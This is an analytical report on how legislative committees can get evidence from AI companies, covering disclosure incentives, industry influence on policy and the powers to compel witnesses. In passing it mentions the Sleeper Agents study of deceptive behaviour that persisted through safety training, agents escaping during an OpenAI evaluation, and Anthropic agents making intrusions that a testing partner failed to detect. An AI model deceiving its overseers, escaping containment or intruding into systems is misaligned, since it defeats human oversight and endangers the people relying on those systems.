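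Disclosure can also do real harm, since a full test report might reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to misuse a model. Smith's notes cover this case too. If disclosure harms the company as much as a rise of 0.1 in the inquiry's estimate would, the company hides the worst 20 per cent of its results, even though everyone knows that it has a result to disclose. A company that pleads confidentiality may therefore be telling the truth, but the inquiry should still treat the refusal as a sign of a bad result, because the company would have disclosed a better one despite the harm. Letting the panel see the report without publishing it reduces that harm and weakens the company's reason for refusing.

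Committees also have limited time. In another version of Milgrom's model, the listener can take in only a few of the available observations, and the interested party shows the most favourable ones. Suppose a company has run 20 tests and presents the three with the lowest severities, of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10. The committee can conclude that the other 17 came out at 0.10 or higher. If the results are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, it should expect those 17 to average 0.55, compared with about 0.08 for the three it was shown. The committee would do better to choose which three it sees, or to have someone draw them at random.

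Some material looks like disclosure but can't be checked. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI firms can win more users with cues of trustworthiness than with disclosures that make a product easier to verify. The paper is about users, but legislators could also be swayed by such cues. A safety report in which every conclusion is the company's own summary is no more checkable than a bare claim, however long or well designed it is.

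### When rival witnesses bring out the truth

Committees often invite a company and its critics to give evidence in the same inquiry, hoping that each will expose what the other leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined whether this works when the information can be verified. A shrewd decision-maker who knows what information matters and what the parties want may not need the competition, because being sceptical about what a party leaves out can be enough. For a decision-maker who lacks that skill or knowledge, competition generally isn't enough, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the need for that skill and knowledge.

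*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives a simple version of the condition from that paper, which is that some party must want the truth known, whatever it turns out to be. For example, an AI company and a safety charity might hold the same test file, with the company wanting the committee to settle on a low figure and the charity a high one. The committee is naive and will guess 0.5 if nobody speaks. The company will produce the file if it shows 0.2, and the charity will produce it if it shows 0.8, so the committee gets the truth without having to think about anyone's motives.

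This no longer works if the charity doesn't have the file, because at 0.8 the only party that holds it wants it to stay private. This is normally the situation with internal tests of frontier models. The charity can still argue that the company is probably hiding something, but the committee has to judge that argument without the file.

Suppose the file is available again, but the charity is replaced by a second AI company that also wants a low estimate. At 0.2 both companies produce the file, and at 0.8 neither does, so the committee learns no more from two companies than it would from one. *A Model Of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) reaches a similar result for claims that nobody can check. When two experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never beneficial, so a committee that has heard a company with a gap of 0.1 gains nothing by adding one with a gap of 0.2.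 When they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and allowing rebuttals can bring out the whole truth.

Krishna and Morgan assume that both experts know the same facts perfectly, whereas each AI company knows about its own models. An inquiry that has asked OpenAI about its incidents therefore still has reason to ask Anthropic about Anthropic's. But if both companies say the industry's risks are manageable, it would be a mistake to treat their agreement as corroboration.

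Fierce competition for customers, like that between the two companies, can make disclosure worse. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies, each of which can publish evidence only about its own drug. Each drug works well for a fifth of patients. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. If neither company publishes, each sells to 25 per cent of patients. If one publishes alone, its share falls to 20 per cent and its rival's rises to 40, because most of the patients who always buy learn that the published drug won't suit them. If both publish, each gets 34 per cent. Both would sell more if both published, but each sells more by withholding its evidence, whatever the other does, so neither publishes. If they had colluded, patients would have learned more. If each company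 could also publish evidence about the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

AI developers are in much the same position when each tests only its own models and fears that frankness will send customers elsewhere. An inquiry could ask each company what it has found in its competitors' products. It could also look for questions on which the companies' interests are opposed, and hear them against each other on those. For example, a company that sells access to its models through its own servers may gain from a ban on publishing model weights (the files needed to run a model), while a company that publishes its weights would lose. The two companies may well have the same interest, however, in whether the law requires any outside testing.

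Someone also has to gather the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) models a principal who hires agents to do this, cannot see how hard they work, and can pay them only according to the final decision. Under those conditions, two advocates with opposed interests either find more than one unbiased investigator or cost less. A lone investigator who has found a strong point for one side may earn nothing by finding one for the other, because the two together leave the decision where it started. An advocate has no such reason to stop. The outside researchers who traced OpenAI's agents in 2026 may have had a similar motive to keep going. The result doesn't count against a neutral investigator whose pay doesn't depend on the decision, which is the usual arrangement for an inquiry's own staff, but it does suggest that a neutral panel should want well-funded critics.

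Even witnesses with opposed interests can fail to bring out all the relevant information. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no witness can drown out another with useless messages, but this happens in Wagner's account of information capture. They also assume that all witnesses speak at once. When witnesses speak in turn, each may keep quiet about something it would like known, for fear of what the others would reveal in reply. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise a 2013 paper by Bhattacharya and Mukherjee, which found that a listener who is unsure whether each witness is informed may do best with witnesses who share the same extreme preference, rather than opposed ones.

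### What the models leave out

In these models, interested parties may lack evidence, but they never sincerely misjudge what they have. People inside AI companies, however, may believe the risk is lower than it is because they have spent years on the product. Sincere error is in one way easier to deal with, because the committee can add a fixed correction if it somehow knows how large the error is. A witness who sincerely reports 0.1 too low won't report 0.2 too low when the committee starts adding 0.1. But penalties for lying don't change what an honest optimist says, and asking for documents helps less than it would in theory. If optimists designed the tests, the internal files will be authentic but still too reassuring.

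Reputation probably makes companies more forthcoming than the simple models imply. Smith cites evidence that corporate managers publish bad news about earnings more often than voluntary-disclosure models can explain, and suggests that they want a reputation for frankness, fear lawsuits or care about later sales. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies the Crawford and Sobel game when the same two parties play it repeatedly, and finds that truth-telling can last if the listener adopts a compromise between what the two sides want that favours the listener. With a gap of 0.1 between the two sides, the listener might respond 0.03 below the true severity in exchange for hearing the true severity every time. A body like the AI Security Institute, which deals with the same developers year after year, could in principle keep up such a bargain, although outsiders might call it too lenient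 towards the industry. A committee that takes evidence for ten weeks and then dissolves has little future treatment to offer or threaten. A company may also care more about its reputation with investors than with legislators, which can make it less forthcoming.

Limited expertise on the inquiry's side does more damage. Members can infer bad results from a company's silence only if they interpret that silence correctly. If they treat a missing result as no information and keep guessing a severity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a company can withhold the worst half of its results, which have an average severity of 0.75, without raising their estimate. Members need to know which tests a careful developer would have run, and few legislators do. A technical adviser who could say "they must have measured this, so ask for it" might help a committee more than another witness. The adviser's past employers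 would matter a good deal, because the adviser could also have a conflict of interest.

Finally, the models treat a company as a single actor, but people within a company disagree. An engineer who thinks a release was reckless has access to the files and wants the bad result known. That engineer can be the opposed party in Milgrom and Roberts's argument, which outside critics usually can't be. The two people who told Reuters about the lawyers' part in OpenAI's internal investigation had an authority that no outsider could have matched. But staff who talk risk their jobs, and some have grievances or shares that give them interests of their own. The absence of a leak doesn't prove much either, because a committee that expects insiders to speak up may be reassured by their silence when they could just as easily have been afraid to talk.

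## How commercial interests can shape the evidence

Before a company's witness testifies to a committee, commercial interests may already have affected what the members have read and whom else they have invited. Critics of company participation describe five main channels: companies can influence which risks people study, which facts reach officials, which outside experts can afford to do research, where officials go to work next, and which policies sound reasonable. Influence through one channel can strengthen another. If no developer measures a risk, there will be little data on it, few researchers will specialize in it, and a committee looking for an expert may not find one.

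### What policy experts reported

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of these channels. Kevin Wei held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The other four were with people at European Union and British organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Interviewees saw a list of ways industry can influence policy, could add to it, and said which mattered most at the time.

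| Channel | Interviews, of 17 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering attention towards some problems, measures or solutions |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding and collaboration that shape research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to technical expertise or prestige |
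| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored content, joint events, ties with journalists |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Money, or favours such as speaking invitations |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying bodies that write standards |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending officials more than they can assess |

These figures show how many interviews singled out a channel, not how much the channel changed any policy. The sample was small and not random, and the list may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, although many were uneasy about how much influence it had. The bottom row is surprising given Wagner's account of agencies overwhelmed with information. The experts worried much more about officials receiving too little information, perhaps because there were still few formal AI rule-makings in which agencies could be overwhelmed.

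*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 "capture mechanisms" and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second. The revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second. The frequency of reported capture therefore depends heavily on who chooses the articles, though Reuters may also miss lobbying that happens in private. Two people coded each article. Before they discussed their differences, they had picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure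 how much capture occurs, and several of their mechanisms, such as hyping a technology, can be present without any rule changing.

### Setting the agenda

An inquiry usually starts from problems that already have a name and some data. Companies can influence which problems those are by hosting workshops for officials, publishing their own safety frameworks, or choosing what to measure. An AI ethics researcher told Wei that companies treat the demographic diversity of generated text and images as the "holy grail" of ethics, and that it is not even a sliver of the problems AI creates. The researcher thought attention to text and image generation left policing, military use and surveillance in the background.

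In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) tried to measure one such gap by searching developers' technical documents from 2022 to 2025, and titles and abstracts at leading AI conferences, for words linked to different risks. Discrimination, factual errors and malicious use came up often. Effects on users' thinking and mental health came up in only 10 of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, and the search found none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. A committee that asked developers for their safety results would therefore hear much more about biological weapons than about whether pupils who rely on chatbots learn to write.

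Companies could produce that pattern by setting the research agenda, but it has other possible causes. Chalkidis and Søgaard list five: legal duties, commercial incentives, how easily people can identify a harm, academics' preference for tractable problems, and industry's influence over academic research. Harm that builds up over months of use is hard to test for in a laboratory, whoever funds the research. Committees also choose subjects that companies would be unlikely to choose, as the Australian Senate did with data centres. Companies' influence over the agenda seems greatest when an inquiry takes its list of risks from their documents. A committee can avoid this by asking teachers, doctors and unions what worries them before it writes its questions.

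### Supplying selected information

Selective disclosure influences a committee even when every statement it receives is true. Wei's interviewees said that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, that developers would not say what was in their training data, and that some claimed to know nothing about how their data suppliers treated workers. Companies also volunteered examples of responsible use, and one think-tank leader thought they did so partly to show that regulation was unnecessary.

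Independent testing should help, but a company may be able to decide whether the test takes place. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). A committee can infer less from this refusal than from a missing test report, because withholding a bad result is direct evidence of a problem with the model, while preventing a test is not. The refusal also leaves the committee with less evidence, since it can't later demand the result of a test that nobody ran. Even if a company agrees to a test, legislators may not see the result. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute often keeps its results private, citing security and intellectual property.

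Those reasons can be good, and companies do not always use their control over information to hide things. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in summer 2026.

### Funding the researchers who appear as independent experts

Companies can influence expert evidence without bribing anyone. A former congressional staffer described to Wei how companies support people who already hold convenient views. Suppose that half of 100 researchers think a risk is manageable and half do not, and a company gives grants and computing time to 20 of the optimists. Nobody changes their mind or writes anything dishonest, but after five years those 20 have more publications and bigger laboratories than the rest. A clerk looking for well-published witnesses will probably find several of them first.

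Companies have many opportunities to influence AI research. Universities often lack the computing power to study large models without a company's help. Yew and Judge point to the AI Safety Fund, which is partly financed by Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI and pays independent researchers to work on subjects such as how to evaluate dangerous capabilities. Meta has paid university staff to build tests for language models. Some strong critics of corporate influence also have ties to companies. One of Wei's interviewees asked a small group of these critics at a conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind laboratory, and a large share had.

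Nobody has measured how such funding affects AI research, but researchers have studied its effects in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review of medical evidence, combined 75 papers that had compared drug and device studies according to who funded them.

| Outcome | Studies sponsored by the manufacturer, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
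|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 times as often | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 in 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, the first row implies that about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. That is a large difference, though well short of the popular suspicion that industry studies always favour the product. The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual measures of quality and were better at blinding (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). The review concluded that standard checks for bias could not explain the gap. It may come from earlier choices, such as comparing a new drug with a weak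 rival or an unsuitable dose. An adviser who checks only whether a company-funded study followed sound methods could miss that kind of bias.

The analogy to AI has weak points. Inquiries into AI mostly investigate harms, and the review's estimate for harms is so imprecise that sponsorship might make a favourable result either rarer or much more common. Manufacturers may also sponsor trials of drugs that they already have reason to think will work, which would produce part of the gap without any distortion. In AI, it isn't always clear which result is favourable. A finding that a model can discover serious software flaws weakens the case that it is safe, but also advertises its abilities. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by a team led by Anthropic researchers, reported that standard safety training failed to remove deceptive behaviour the team had deliberately trained into models. A simple theory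 of sponsorship bias would not predict that a company's researchers would publish such a result. On the other hand, drug trials have public registries, agreed outcomes and a regulator that sees the data. AI evaluations mostly have none of these, so the bias could easily be larger. The drug figures are a good reason to ask every expert witness about funding and computing access, but they do not justify discounting an AI study by 27 per cent.

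### Moving staff between government and company

A move from government to industry can affect policy at three points. Officials who hope for a job may go easy on a future employer. During any overlap between the two posts, they may favour the company or pass on what they learn. Afterwards, they take their contacts with them. Wei's interviewees disagreed about how much this mattered in early 2024. One expected it to grow towards the scale of the defence industry, since a company's fortunes might depend on how an agency interprets one line of law. Another recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had joined Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first private forum on AI.

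Matt Clifford's case involves all three points. Clifford was an AI adviser to the British prime minister, wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA.

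Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" because much of ARIA's research is on AI or uses it. She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect ARIA's independence and commercially valuable information, and whether it would ever consider a conflict too serious to solve by recusal (stepping out of particular decisions).

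Clifford resigned before the reply was due, writing that he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) observes that the facts fit both accounts. Onwurah still thought that "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

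The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and had agreed safeguards with the department's most senior civil servant in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and ARIA's information could not be used to the company's advantage. After his resignation, he was to stay on until 6 November under tighter terms. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's process. He did not answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious for recusal to resolve.

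Officials had known about the job for a month and thought the overlap was manageable. Clifford resigned less than a week after the public and Parliament learned of the arrangement, although no new facts had emerged. The tighter terms then applied to a two-month handover, but the case for them had been at least as strong when he expected to stay longer.

Nothing in the published letters suggests that Clifford did Anthropic a favour in any of his public roles. The letters also omit when his talks with the company began, which is needed to examine the first of the three points. Recusal at ARIA does not address the contacts he keeps. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI Strategy*, complained that British start-ups would now be competing against the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was meant to be their champion. The complaint has some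 force, but a government that wants advisers who understand the industry will keep hiring people whom the industry also wants. One of Wei's interviewees thought that few credible leaders on AI policy both had no industry ties and would refuse an industry job later. A waiting period between the two jobs would reduce the problem, but the government would lose some good candidates.

### Framing what counts as reasonable

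Finally, commercial interests can affect which policies a committee considers seriously. Yew and Judge give the most developed version of this argument in the context of AI safety. They draw on legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that a company can reduce the burden of law by avoiding existing rules or by changing future ones, and they argue that safety techniques can protect people and also help companies change future rules.

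Their main example is the testing of models for dangerous capabilities. Developers describe these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments such as "if a model reaches this level, we will add these safeguards". When legislators propose binding rules, the same developers say that the science is still young. OpenAI told an American government consultation in 2023 that risk evaluation was "nascent" and asked for public effort to mature it. Anthropic wrote in 2024, about California's SB 1047 bill, that this nascency was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary commitments look more scientific while allowing binding rules to be delayed.

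Both statements could be true, because a test can be good enough to guide a company's own caution but too unreliable to decide whether someone has broken the law. Yew and Judge say they are not arguing that the techniques fail to protect anyone. Voluntary commitments can also change a company's behaviour. Yew and Judge cite Anthropic's 2023 promise that its framework would not disrupt the availability of its products as a sign of how little such frameworks may change, but in 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security and misuse safeguards to a new model under that framework. Their argument is most useful as a prompt for a follow-up question. A witness who says the science is too young for a law should have to say what result would make it mature enough, and by when.

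Competition with China is another common frame. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country can make itself safer by removing safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri argues that a race without guardrails endangers everyone in it. Companies use the frame, and Wei's interviewees heard it regularly. But many officials worried about China long before an AI company mentioned it, so the frame's popularity in government is weak evidence of company influence. Birhane and colleagues found the related claim that regulation stifles innovation in 16 of their 100 articles. This is also weak evidence of company influence, since politicians may believe the claim for their own reasons.

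Several of Wei's interviewees said that companies had promoted a third frame, which presents rules on the uses of AI as the moderate alternative to rules on the models themselves. Such rules would move duties from the few developers of general models to the many businesses that build on them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to examine that choice. In its model, a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a general developer chooses how safe and how capable to make its technology, and a specialist firm then adapts it. Across a wide range of settings, a weak standard that binds only the specialist lowers safety, whereas suitable standards for both players can improve both safety and performance. This is only a model, and a strong rule on uses might work well. Still, a committee told that regulating uses is the safe middle course should know that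 this approach could leave people less safe than no rule at all.

### Do large developers want strict rules?

There is also an older worry that companies want strict rules rather than weak ones. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but a third for a start-up that takes in $30 million. A large developer might accept the cost because its smaller rivals could not afford it.

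Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, argues that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit them for economic or political advantage. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, makes a similar argument using the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists did so out of conviction, and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. In AI, safety advocates would be the Baptists and incumbent companies the bootleggers. Dickinson adds that the bootleggers tend to win because the benefits of a badly designed rule go to a few firms that will lobby hard for it, while the costs are spread over a public that barely notices.

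Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 is an often cited example. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. OpenAI was then the best-known company in the field, so a licensing requirement might have protected its lead. In the same hearing, though, Altman said that new rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source work.

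Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Altman told the Senate commerce committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. At the TED conference a few weeks earlier, he had said he no longer thought a licensing agency was quite the right proposal because he had learned more about how government works, though he still believed very advanced models needed external safety testing.

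That may be the whole explanation, but others also fit the facts. The government was open to regulating AI in 2023 and hostile to it in 2025, so Altman's position matched the government's both times. By 2025 OpenAI also faced strong Chinese competitors, which an American licence would not have held back. If the 2023 proposal was meant to protect OpenAI's lead, the same motive could explain the 2025 position. A committee can't determine Altman's motives from two transcripts, but it can ask which facts about licensing changed between the two dates, and it should not rely on either answer as neutral expertise.

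Large developers do not always support strict rules. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* records that much of the industry opposed SB 1047, which would have required safety measures for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta were among the opponents. Most of Wei's interviewees feared that rules would be weak or absent. Only three discussed using regulation against competitors, and one of them said regulatory barriers meant nothing when a training run costs a billion dollars.

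SB 1047 is a poorer test than it looks of whether large AI developers use regulation against start-ups. Its cost threshold spared most small firms, so the bill burdened large developers without giving them an advantage over smaller rivals. A company that wanted to use regulation against start-ups would have opposed it too. The more careful version of the theory concerns rules that apply to every firm, and rules with thresholds can come closer to that over time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a limit set at today's frontier will cover many more models in a few years, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Ball would rather regulate the largest companies than particular models, and would let several government-licensed private bodies compete to oversee them. But a developer that can choose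 its overseer has some power over it, and Wei and colleagues count auditors and private regulators among the bodies that industry can capture.

Anthropic's record differs from OpenAI's and does not fully fit either account. In July 2024 it said it would support SB 1047 if legislators amended it, and it objected in particular to enforcement before any harm had occurred. In August, after amendments, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. The governor vetoed the bill. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed a successor, SB 53, which became law that month and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also opposed a federal plan to block state AI laws for ten years.

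Anthropic had already published a framework, so SB 53 required little new of it and prevented competitors from saving money by doing less. A former congressional staffer told Wei that large companies may want a law that copies their current practice and makes everyone else match it. That is a commercial interest, but the law may still be a good one. The heaviest duties in SB 53 fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the rivals it burdens are mostly other very large companies. The claim about strict rules fits both companies' records less well than a narrower claim, that they tend to accept duties close to what they already do and to resist giving anyone else the decision about when a model is ready for release.

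### Capture, influence or only an interest

To meet the Carpenter and Moss test, one must give a defensible account of the public interest, then show that policy moved away from it and that industry deliberately caused much of that shift. In another case, which Yew and Judge recount, Google asked the European Union in 2021 to keep open-source software outside its AI Act, and the final act exempts much of it.

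| Episode | Did policy move the company's way? | Evidence that the company caused it | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford's move to Anthropic | Nothing published shows this | None | An interest |
| Altman's 2023 licensing proposal | No, Congress created no such agency | None needed | An interest, openly argued |
| Anthropic's refusal of a British test | No change of policy shown | The company made the decision itself | Influence over evidence |
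| Opposition to SB 1047 | Yes, the governor vetoed it | Strong lobbying, but the governor gave reasons of his own | Probable influence |
| Europe's open-source exemption | Yes, in large part | A written request, which others also made | Influence |
| Anthropic's support for SB 53 | Yes | One supporter among many | Influence, with no clear harm to the public |

None of these cases meets the test for capture. The European exemption comes closest, because Google asked for it in writing and got much of what it asked for. But it fails at the first step, because academics and small firms use open models too, and a reasonable person could think the exemption good for the public. The veto of SB 1047 has the same problem, since people with no stake in the industry disagreed about whether the bill was wise.

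Wei and colleagues use a looser definition, under which industry influence must have produced a policy outcome against the public interest, but nobody has to prove intent. This would cover a committee that absorbed the industry's outlook without anyone planning it. Applying the definition still requires agreement on what the public interest is, and the researchers heard 14 different goals for AI regulation in 17 interviews. An inquiry could make later accusations easier to test by stating at the outset what it thinks regulation is for, and by publishing its early drafts with the changes each company requested.

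## Invitations, refusals and the power to compel

A committee that wants evidence from a company first decides whom to ask. It normally sends a letter, then negotiates the date and the witness with the company's staff, and considers compulsion only if the negotiation fails. The public sees little of this process beyond a list of names, even though a committee that hears the wrong person may never learn what it wanted to know.

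### Who chooses the witness

Members of a British select committee agree on the witness list, usually with suggestions from the clerks, and the chair tends to have the most say. Australian committees work in much the same way. In the US Congress, the committee chair, who belongs to the majority party, chooses the witnesses. House rules let the minority call its own witnesses for at least one day, but only after the majority has scheduled a hearing.

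A committee can invite a particular executive, but the company may offer someone else, who will know different things. A chief executive can commit the company to a course of action and can't easily blame a superior, but may not know the details. A policy director knows the bill under discussion, has practised for the hearing, and can respond to an awkward question by promising to write later. The engineer who ran a test can explain what the monitoring showed, but companies seldom send engineers, and a junior employee can't speak for the firm. If a committee wants to know why OpenAI let an evaluation continue after seeing models escape in late May, the person who ran the evaluation would probably be a better witness than Sam Altman.

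Some useful witnesses are outside the company's control. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (Freking, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said publicly that the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. A former employee can describe what colleagues knew, but the information goes out of date and the witness may hold a grudge. Contractors can also be useful witnesses. According to The Next Web, House Democrats asked Anthropic in August why its evaluation partner, Irregular, had failed to detect intrusions by Anthropic's agents. Irregular could have answered that better than Anthropic could. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) argues that the government should evaluate systemic failures with a view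 to regulation. An investigation with that aim needs people from several levels of a company, not just the chief executive.

The number of companies that appear together also affects how closely each can be questioned. If ten members share a 90-minute session equally, each member has nine minutes. With one company present, a member can ask a question and try again if the witness evades it. With four, a member who questions them all has just over two minutes for each company, and the witnesses can leave a hard question to whichever of them is most ready to answer it.

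Inviting critics lets a committee hear the companies contradicted, but only on subjects the critics know about. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were due before Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 6 October 2026, as was the ABC, the public broadcaster. The ABC had dismissed as a fallacy the companies' argument that they could not feasibly license content from so many owners, according to AAP's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026). It was well placed to dispute that argument because it handles large volumes of copyright material, but it could not have told the committee what an agent had done inside OpenAI's systems.

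### Powers on paper

| Body | How it compels | Penalty for refusing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons select committee | Summons for people and papers | Contempt of the House, in practice a reprimand | The House last fined anyone in 1666 |
| British statutory inquiry | Notice from the chair | A fine of up to £1,000 or a prison term; the High Court can also enforce the notice | No practical force abroad |
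| Australian parliamentary committee | Summons for people and papers | Up to six months in prison, or a fine of up to A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company | The House or Senate must vote for a penalty and rarely does; no practical force abroad |
| US congressional committee | Subpoena | Up to a year in prison and a fine | The majority must want it, and prosecutors must agree to bring a case |
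| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Civil investigative demand | A court order, then contempt of court | Only covers matters within its remit, and mostly private |

Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in Britain's EU referendum, refused to appear before a Commons committee in 2018. The House found him in contempt and admonished him in April 2019, but this did not prevent him from becoming the prime minister's chief adviser that July. American penalties can be more serious. Former Trump advisers Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro each served four months in prison in 2024 for defying subpoenas from a House committee. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it has declined to do so for other people whom the House held in contempt.

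The Australian Senate's 1988 resolutions direct committees to invite witnesses first and to summon them only if the circumstances warrant it. They also entitle witnesses to reasonable notice.

The British and Australian powers are weakest against the people these committees most want to hear. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic live in the United States, where a summons from London or Canberra has no practical force. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, repeatedly declined to appear before a Commons committee in 2018, and the committee could only threaten to summon him the next time he entered the country. In November that year, the same committee learned that the founder of Six4Three, an American software firm that was suing Facebook, was staying in London. The Serjeant at Arms, who enforces the House's orders, delivered a demand for documents, and the founder handed over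 internal Facebook papers that a Californian court had sealed. Because the power depends on where a person is, a Commons committee has a stronger hold over the leadership of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, than over that of OpenAI or Anthropic.

A committee can summon a company's local staff instead. But the local offices of American technology firms tend to handle sales and government relations, so a local employee may truthfully say that the engineers in San Francisco would know the answer. The committee will have similar trouble getting documents that nobody in the country controls.

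Legislators often ask for testimony under oath, as the House Democrats did. An oath makes less difference in the United States than in Britain. In the United States, lying to a committee's investigation is a crime even if the witness is unsworn, and it carries the same five-year maximum sentence as perjury. That crime probably does not cover a false reply to the Democrats' own letters, since no committee sent them. In Britain, an unsworn witness who lies to a select committee commits a contempt, which rarely has consequences, but a sworn witness who lies can be prosecuted for perjury. Commons committees seldom take evidence on oath.

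Witnesses generally have more legal protection in Britain and Australia than in the United States. Parliamentary privilege covers them in the first two countries, whereas testimony to Congress can generally be used in court unless the witness has been granted immunity. Individuals, but not companies, may refuse to answer Congress if the answer could incriminate them. A lawyer might therefore prefer a client to testify in Canberra rather than Washington. However, Australia's privilege does not bind a court in California, so someone suing OpenAI there could try to quote an answer its witness gave in Sydney.

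### The refusals of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the Commons science and culture committees held a joint session on the government's proposals for AI and copyright. Google and OpenAI declined to attend because the government's consultation was still open, Screen Daily reported. This is a weak reason. An open consultation doesn't stop a respondent from explaining its own position, though it might prevent a minister from announcing a conclusion. The consultation was also still open for everyone who did give evidence that day.

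Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, then wrote to the policy directors of both companies with four questions to answer by 2 April. One was whether the companies had proposed technology that could make the use of copyright works "entirely transparent". Another was whether they would publish their responses to the consultation, which the committee wanted to see either way. She also asked them to send someone to any future public session.

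By then the two committees had already sent the government their recommendations. One, made in the absence of Google and OpenAI, was that the government should not go ahead with any option until there was a working technical solution. The two companies probably knew as much as anyone about whether such a solution was possible, and Onwurah called it "critical" to understand whether they thought it was.

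Written questions can be as useful as oral evidence. The chair of the Commons Treasury Committee, Meg Hillier, sent 12 questions to each of six technology firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for an inquiry into AI in financial services. Pinsent Masons' *UK Treasury Committee challenges industry giants over AI for financial services roles* notes that the main cloud providers got a different set from the firms that focus on models. When similar companies answer identical questions, a gap in one reply is easy to see. However, the committee can't follow up immediately on a written answer, and lawyers have weeks to revise it.

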